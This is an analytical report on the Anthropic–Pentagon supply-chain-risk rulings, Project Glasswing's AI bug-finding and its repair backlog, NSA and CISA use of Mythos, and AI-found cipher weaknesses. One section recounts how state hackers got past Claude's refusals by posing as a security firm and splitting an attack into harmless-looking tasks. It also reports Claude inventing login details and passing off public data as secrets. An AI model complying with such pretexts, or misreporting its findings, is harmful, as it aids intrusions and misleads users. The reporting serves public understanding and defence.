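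Much of the evidence for Anthropic's case came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the same two limits had been in force for two years without objection from the department, which had granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

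Her second ground was that the Fifth Amendment required the government, which had shown no emergency, to warn Anthropic and hear its reply before acting.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the older law, which is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Michael's evidence of a threat was weak. He had written that Anthropic demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In court he based this on his claim that Anthropic had told officials at a meeting on 4 December to call when they needed an exception. His memo also cited an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation, apparently the Maduro raid, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

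The government's technical argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The department also tests each new version and decides when to install it. Officials conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, which left their distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single it out.

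The Pentagon also made procedural errors. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. Lin also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But she ruled that Hegseth had acted unlawfully in barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, after the government conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

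The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer says that Lin's decision gives too little weight to what the military must be able to demand, and that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good argument for replacing a supplier, which Lin allowed, but a poor one for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

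### Why the appeals court disagreed

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies the government its use.
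2. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves through the training of each new version.
3. Anthropic's motives may be noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."
4. The Pentagon cannot avoid the risk by keeping an old version, because it needs AI that keeps improving.
5. Hegseth could therefore reasonably exclude Claude.

Katsas was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in battle and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It held that any mistake about advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and didn't change Hegseth's mind.

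The second step applies to every frontier AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safety stack, for example, is partly meant to block requests that military users might make. If training a model this way is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the law lets the Pentagon designate any of these companies, with only its own restraint limiting which ones it chooses.

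Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao.

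The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so the two rulings can both be right about what counts as a supply chain risk. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, while the majority found that Hegseth excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term and that its advocacy for AI safety played no part.

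The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority, because Hegseth offered to leave Anthropic alone if it signed, which suggests that he cared mainly about the term. But Anthropic's refusal doesn't explain why he tried to cut it off from every company that sells to the military, or why Michael listed bad press among the reasons for a security finding. Each court may have described part of what happened. Perhaps Anthropic lost its contract because it refused the term, and was punished more harshly because of the publicity.

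On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses him from giving the notice Congress required. It also argues that the ruling gives an American company less protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations get, and ignores Hegseth's statements about the company's ideology.

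By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order went to the Ninth Circuit, which paused it at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The litigation could take years to resolve.

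### What changed for the Pentagon

Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere, including with civilian agencies. Government lawyers also told Lin's court that the older designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or even as a general tool for writing Pentagon software. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

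Replacing Claude took most of the year. Vincent reported that on 10 September Michael said the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the last tenth of the classified work would move by the end of the month. The 180-day deadline had passed at the beginning of September, so the department was slightly late. It has not publicly confirmed that it finished.

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the government could do. Before the dispute, Anthropic's model was the only frontier model on classified networks, and its terms forbade two uses. Now the Pentagon has several models on terms that allow all lawful uses, although OpenAI and Google attached limits of varying strength. At most, the refusal delayed the two forbidden uses by the few months it took to install other models. It caused even that delay only if the Pentagon wanted to use AI in these ways, which it denies, and would have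 obeyed limits it knew Anthropic couldn't monitor.

It is harder to estimate how much the break hurt the Pentagon. Michael says the change has "been great", and that troops on Maven like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and find Grok faster than either. He led the failed negotiations, so he has a strong incentive to say this, and the department has published no comparison. Other officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's technology. Amodei discussed the company's new Mythos model with senior White House staff in April, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

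The dispute also hurt companies that had no part in it. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. However, if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon has gained valuable leverage, because future defence secretaries can threaten any AI supplier with the same designation and point to a case in which it worked.

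### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The designations put far more revenue at risk, because many of its customers also sell to the government. The company estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

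By September, Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters. Government lawyers replied that its valuation had risen and that it was still speaking freely. Lin gave their argument little weight because her own order had been preventing most of the harm since March. Both sides could be right, because a fast-growing company can lose billions in sales and still rise in value. Investors were looking forward to Anthropic's stock market listing even as the appeals court ruled against the company.

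Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing because most of its customers are private businesses and a judge blocked the most damaging measures within a month. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have had neither protection, and might well have gone bankrupt before any court reached a final decision. Other companies therefore can't safely assume that they would survive refusing.

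### Whether rivals would do the work anyway

Among American companies, the prediction that a rival would step in proved correct almost at once. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth and Amodei met in February, and Hegseth told Amodei at the meeting that he had alternatives. OpenAI reached its deal within hours of the deadline, and Google followed in April.

But rivals choose whether to replace a company that refuses. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits in February, Hegseth could not have found another frontier model on his terms. He would have had to compromise, wait, use weaker models or try to compel one of the companies. Each company can truthfully say that another would do the work, but only because the others reason the same way. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit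 while their employers supplied the Pentagon.

A replacement also has to be good enough. General models from the leading companies are similar enough that the military could swap one for another within months. A company with a capability that its competitors lacked could delay a government for longer by refusing, at least until they caught up.

Supporters of military work are often thinking of another rival, China. Chinese military researchers have been adapting language models for military use. A June 2024 paper by a team that included researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The team had built it on an early version of Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. More recent projects use Chinese models. In February 2025 the state-owned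 arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models and could drive itself on support missions. Several Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek.

These examples show that China will not wait for American companies to agree on ethics. They are much weaker evidence of how well the systems work, because a research paper, a product launch and a tender don't prove that a system works in combat. ChatBIT also shows the risk of relying on terms of use, since Meta had published Llama for anyone to download and had no practical way to take it back. Anthropic keeps its models on servers that it or its partners control, so it can refuse a customer much more effectively.

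The argument that refusing weakens the United States against China is also hard to reconcile with the argument that refusing is futile because American rivals will step in. If rivals quickly replace the company that refuses, the refusal hardly weakens the United States against China. If they can't, refusing may weaken the US military, but then it isn't futile. People who call Anthropic's refusal both pointless and dangerous need to explain which they mean. Now that the Pentagon has switched to other models, "pointless" is easier to defend than "dangerous", at least with regard to the Pentagon's own capabilities.

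### What would show a lasting effect

The best evidence would be a law that binds the government whichever company supplies the model, such as one requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' location data, or one requiring a person to approve attacks by autonomous weapons. Crediting Anthropic would also take evidence that legislators acted partly because of the dispute, since campaigners were pressing for bills to restrict data purchases long before it began.

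A change in the Pentagon's standard contract would be nearly as good, but the January instruction still pushes it in the opposite direction. OpenAI's added wording on surveillance protects Americans only from misuse of OpenAI's models. A clause that every supplier had to include would be much stronger evidence, especially with independent checks.

If the full D.C. Circuit adopted Henderson's reading, a company could openly refuse a contract term without risking this kind of designation. If the September ruling survives, Anthropic's stand may have made refusal riskier for everyone else. Suppliers' behavior when their contracts next come up for renewal would offer further evidence. If a company asks for real limits and keeps its contract, that would suggest the Pentagon has become more willing to bargain, but if nobody asks, the designation has probably frightened them.

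## Whether cyber defence can be kept apart from cyber attack

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it was helping companies and parts of the US government find security flaws in their software. This work is dual use, so it is a hard test of whether a company can help only defenders, although people who would limit AI companies to protective work often see it as a good example of such work.

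### Where repair and attack part ways

Suppose programmers assumed that their program would never receive a message longer than 1,000 characters. A longer message might crash the program or, worse, let the sender take control of it. A model looking for this kind of mistake reads the code, picks out suspicious places and tests each one, for instance by sending a long message to see whether the program crashes. Up to this point, the work is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it.

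A defender then reports the flaw to the people who maintain the program. They write and release a correction, called a patch, which users install. An attacker instead keeps the flaw secret and builds an exploit, a tool that uses the flaw to steal data or control a machine. The attacker then uses the exploit on someone who has not installed a patch.

Cyber defence and cyber attack partly overlap. Defenders write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw matters, and many companies hire penetration testers to attack their own systems. This work is defensive because the system's owner has agreed to it and gets the results. Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old version of a program with the new one to see where the flaw was.

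### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic says this ability came from the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If so, any company that makes a model much better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

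Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse.

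By then, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. That flaw was 27 years old. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The maintainers have since patched both flaws.

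*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Glasswing was meant to let defenders use that time, which makes it a practical trial of Bostrom's differential technological development.

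### Why repair has fallen behind

A head start only helps if people fix what they find, and they have fixed far fewer flaws than they have found. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software. At the beginning of November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, with no fix recorded.

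Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) shows more fixes than the ledger for the same date, at 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Since then the dashboard figure has risen by 208 and the ledger figure by only 15, so the ledger is probably out of date and 629 is the better estimate. Even by that estimate, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight reported flaws.

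The backlog is also growing. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by early June. By November the share fixed had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number still open had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic's models had produced almost 38,000 candidate flaws in all, most of which no person had yet reviewed.

Faster discovery doesn't help much at this stage, as a simple example shows. Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 flaws, the defenders' model finds 100 a week, and the maintainers can repair 20 a week. After 10 weeks the defenders know about every flaw, but 800 are still open. If attackers get an equally good model after 26 weeks, the maintainers will have repaired 520 flaws, leaving 480. The attackers could find all of those in about five weeks, while the maintainers would need another 24 to repair them.

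If the defenders' model had found 200 flaws a week instead of 100, there would still be 480 open when the attackers got their own model. But if the maintainers had been able to repair 40 a week, they would have finished in week 25, just in time. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws first, but they need to know which ones those are. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%, so Claude's ratings do little to help maintainers choose what to repair first.

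The flaws in the backlog were there before Glasswing found them, and an attacker might have found them anyway, so the backlog doesn't mean that Glasswing made software less safe. The new dangers are that someone could steal the list of unrepaired flaws and that poor reports could use up maintainers' time. The second is already happening to some extent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 of them by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists the other nine as undecided.

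That is much worse than Anthropic's dashboard suggests, since outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But curl is only one project, and Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed if someone else had already reported the flaw or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company is limited by the number of people available to check findings. The new service lets maintainers ask for scans and sort through the results themselves, which helps with Anthropic's shortage of reviewers but may worsen the maintainers' own.

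The public figures also leave out much of Glasswing's benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. These partners appear to be fixing many flaws. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla used Mythos to help fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, more than all the fixes in Anthropic's ledger. Unlike the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects in their spare time, large companies can pay engineers to handle large numbers of reports.

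Models could write the patches too, and many partners already use Mythos Preview for this. But a patch can look right and still leave the flaw open. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without damaging anything else, and both models had a low success rate. Patches often closed some ways of exploiting a flaw but missed others, or passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers began this work in May 2026 and did not test Mythos, so newer models may do better. For now, skilled people have to check the patches, and too few people have the skills to do it.

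### What the NSA and CISA have done with Mythos

The NSA is probably the American agency that would gain most from Mythos. It protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. These two jobs conflict, because a flaw that the NSA reports for repair soon becomes useless for spying.

In April Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the agency belongs to the same department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of the sources said that other parts of the department were using the model too. Axios could not find out what the NSA was doing with it, but other organisations with access were using it mostly to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

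American intelligence agencies did the same in at least one test. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the agencies had worked with Anthropic, through Glasswing, to run Mythos against highly secure government systems, and that it found flaws within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had already mentioned the test at a public hearing on 11 June, saying, citing the head of the NSA, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems".

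The official's account is less alarming than Warner's. Warner described an attack, while the official described only finding flaws, which attackers and defenders both do. Finding a flaw within hours does not mean that the model could exploit it within hours, and the official did not say that it had. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, adds that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody has claimed an outsider got in.

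The most important report came from the Financial Times, which said in June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help staff use and customise it. The newspaper's sources thought the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations. Tom's Hardware gives a fairly full summary in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses.

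Many outlets repeated this story, but all relied on one report, which was based on two people familiar with the arrangement, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). The story is plausible because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, and Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations by January 2026. For the same reason, the work would not cross either of Anthropic's red lines.

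It would, however, fit poorly with Anthropic's presentation of Glasswing as an attempt to use the model's abilities "for defensive purposes". Anthropic did disclose in April that it had discussed Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. A careful reader could have guessed from this that the government was interested in both, but not that Anthropic's own staff might help with the offensive side.

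CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is a much simpler case because it is a civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and services such as power and water, and has no mission to break into foreign systems. But it seems to have received Mythos later than the NSA. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 11 June that officials had considered having the agency scan federal networks with the model. Less than a week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that access had begun about a week before publication, but that the White House had given no clear guidance. By July CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code, according to unnamed sources in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026).

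Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But in August the agency's deputy director said publicly that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA also has a leading role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. This could further blur the boundary between defence and attack, because some of the testers would work for an agency that breaks into networks.

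### How OpenAI decides who gets its cyber tools

OpenAI began by restricting its cyber tools through identity checks, whereas Anthropic began with a short list of organisations whose software many other people depend on. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security workers verify who they are and get a model that refuses less of their work. Companies can apply for whole teams. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to be more permissive for approved defenders. Its Project Daybreak, announced in June, also enlists partners to repair software.

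The two approaches have since become more alike. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer automatic blocks. It also moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

OpenAI's approach reaches people whom a short list would miss, such as the only security engineer at a small hospital. This is partly why OpenAI objected when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But approving more users also creates more chances for an impostor to get in or for an approved user to misuse the model. Both companies mainly check who users are, which is easier than checking what they do with the model once approved.

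### Hackers who claimed to be defenders

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how misleading a user's description of their work can be. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and investigated for about ten days. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, among others, and had broken into a small number of them.

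According to Anthropic's report on the campaign, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few important decisions. Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered.

Claude's training should have made it refuse to help. To get round this, the hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company and doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A real penetration tester might have asked for many of the same things, so the requests alone did not show whether the owners of the networks had agreed to the testing.

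Anthropic eventually caught the hackers because their work ran on its servers, where it could study their activity as a whole. It banned their accounts, warned the victims it had identified and shared what it had learned with the authorities. Sharing information in this way is easier to defend than giving an agency a powerful model. The attackers already know their own methods, so telling a government about them mostly helps the people under attack. An intelligence agency could still copy a clever technique, but it would gain much less than from a new model or a list of unrepaired flaws.

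How much such sharing helps depends on how detailed it is. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's public report contained none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the hackers' machines, that other organisations could have looked for in their own networks. A company can share those details privately, but then the public cannot judge how useful they were.

### What a company can check

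It is hard to limit a model to defence. A company can train a model to refuse to write exploits, or add classifiers that block them, and then test whether this works. Anthropic did something similar in June when it released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, to the public. But the limits also hinder defenders who need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so both companies loosen them for approved users. Shortly before Fable came out, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no AI developer with safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. Even a model that never wrote an exploit would still find flaws, and an attacker could then write the exploits for them.

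Cyber defence can be kept fairly separate from attack when the customer's job is to protect, as with CISA or a hospital security team. A company can check who these customers are and refuse everyone else. But this doesn't work for the NSA, which both protects and attacks. A defensive agency could also pass what it finds to an offensive one.

People use a model defensively when the system's owner has agreed to the work and any flaw they find goes to someone who will repair it. A company can check this best when it does part of the work itself. Through its scanning service for open-source software, for example, Anthropic can confirm that the person who asks for a scan maintains the program, send the results only to that person and later look for a patch. When customers use the model through the company's servers, the company can watch for signs of an attack, though the Chinese campaign shows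 that it may notice them late.

A secret government network is the hardest case. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude Gov, and there is no public record of what the company can see when the NSA uses Mythos. Engineers inside the agency might learn more, but secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell. If NSA staff used Mythos to find a flaw in a program that both Americans and Chinese officials rely on, Anthropic might be unable to tell whether they had reported the flaw or kept it to exploit.

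## Who should be told first when AI finds a security weakness

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether an agency reports a security flaw so it can be fixed or keeps it secret for spying. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, US citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

### How the US government decides

The procedure is called the vulnerabilities equities process. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have at stake. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, it works roughly like this:

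1. An agency that learns of a flaw checks whether it is new and not publicly known. If so, the agency submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends reporting or keeping it.
2. Other agencies have five working days to claim an interest and say whether they agree.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. If the decision is to report the flaw, the maker should normally hear within seven working days. If the government keeps it, the board reconsiders every year.

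The board includes the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department (with the NSA), but also Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. It considers how many people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies.

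The exemptions matter for AI companies because agreements with partners can restrict what the government reveals. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. A company that reported a flaw under a confidentiality agreement might similarly put it outside the process, even without meaning to. The charter also exempts some sensitive operations and does not treat badly configured systems as flaws.

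Outsiders can't easily check the results. In its first public count, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but didn't say how many it had kept secret.

### EternalBlue and Dual_EC_DRBG

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an intruder take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after it learned that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

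In May hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. A patch had been available for two months, but the victims had not installed it. They would have had years to install one if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

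Dual_EC_DRBG was a standard way of producing random numbers, which encryption programs need for making keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted it in 2006 with the NSA's encouragement. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. The suspected back door works like this:

1. The program multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the result as its "random" number.
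2. It multiplies P by s and uses the result to set the next s.
3. Suppose the people who chose the points know a number d such that P = dQ. They see an output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits and recover sQ.
4. They multiply this by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, they now know the next s and can predict every later number.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out this possibility in 2007, though they could not show that anyone knew d. In 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a back door in the standard. NIST then told people to stop using it. The NSA has never confirmed the story.

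Other people can also take over a back door. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its software. Researchers later showed that the intruders had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC with a different one, which probably let them read customers' encrypted traffic.

### How long a flaw stays secret

An agency can also lose a secret without a leak if someone else finds the same flaw. If the probability of this is p each year, the chance that the flaw is still secret after t years is (1 − p)^t.

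Two studies from 2017, before AI models were any good at finding security flaws, estimated the chance that someone else would find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined about 200 flaws from a private stockpile and put the chance at roughly 6%. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and put it at 15 to 20%. The RAND figure may be lower partly because professionals stockpile flaws that are hard to find.

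Nobody has a reliable figure for p today, but it could be much higher. Suppose four groups have similar AI models, and each has an independent one in three chance of finding a particular flaw within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80%.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
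| 6% (RAND) | 98% | 94% | 88% | 73% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 96% | 85% | 72% | 44% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 95% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 80% (illustrative) | 67% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |

These figures leave out theft. Adding a 5% annual chance that someone steals the secret lowers the five-year figure in the RAND row from 73% to 57%.

Suppose that keeping a flaw secret for a year would bring intelligence worth $10 million, and that a hostile discoverer would do $100 million of damage. If the chance of someone else finding the flaw that year is 6%, the expected damage is $6 million, so keeping it secret looks worthwhile. At 15% the expected damage is $15 million, and at 80% it is $80 million, both more than the intelligence is worth. These figures assume that every discoverer is hostile. Some would be friendly and get the flaw fixed, which would reduce the damage but also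 end the spying.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the groups search independently. AI models probably don't search independently, since they learn from similar data and may look in the same places. An obscure flaw might therefore escape all of them. But one model finding a flaw is good evidence that another can, so p is likely to be highest for the flaws that AI companies report.

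AI also makes it easier for an agency to find a replacement for any flaw it gives up. An agency could still reasonably keep a flaw for a short operation, because even a flaw with an 80% chance of becoming known to others within a year has an 87% chance of staying secret for a month. The case for a long-term stockpile is much weaker. The backlog of repairs is a poor reason to keep one, since any flaw that an intelligence agency wants to keep is useful for attack and should be among the first repaired.

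### The encryption findings of 2026

A weakness in a cipher is harder to handle than a flaw in one program. RSA, a widely used cipher, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely slow by any publicly known method. Elliptic curve cryptography also relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. If someone finds a shortcut for reversing either calculation, no single company can release a patch that solves the problem. Everyone who uses the cipher has to switch to one based on different mathematics, which takes years. NIST has already approved some of these replacements, called post-quantum cryptography because they are designed to withstand quantum computers.

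*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately warning the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

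Accounts of the pause differ slightly. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Reuters, relying on two unnamed people, reported that all three stopped, Anthropic in October and Google in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises reports from two other outlets. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using its models for such research because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research to be done by a small team working closely with the agency.

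The public heard on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". A separate statement from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was not yet an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, after private briefings, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the advice. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, named RSA and elliptic curve cryptography as the systems to worry about.

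Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". The companies did not name the ciphers or say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. According to Faisal, the Financial Times' sources said that RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites using RSA, was not compromised.

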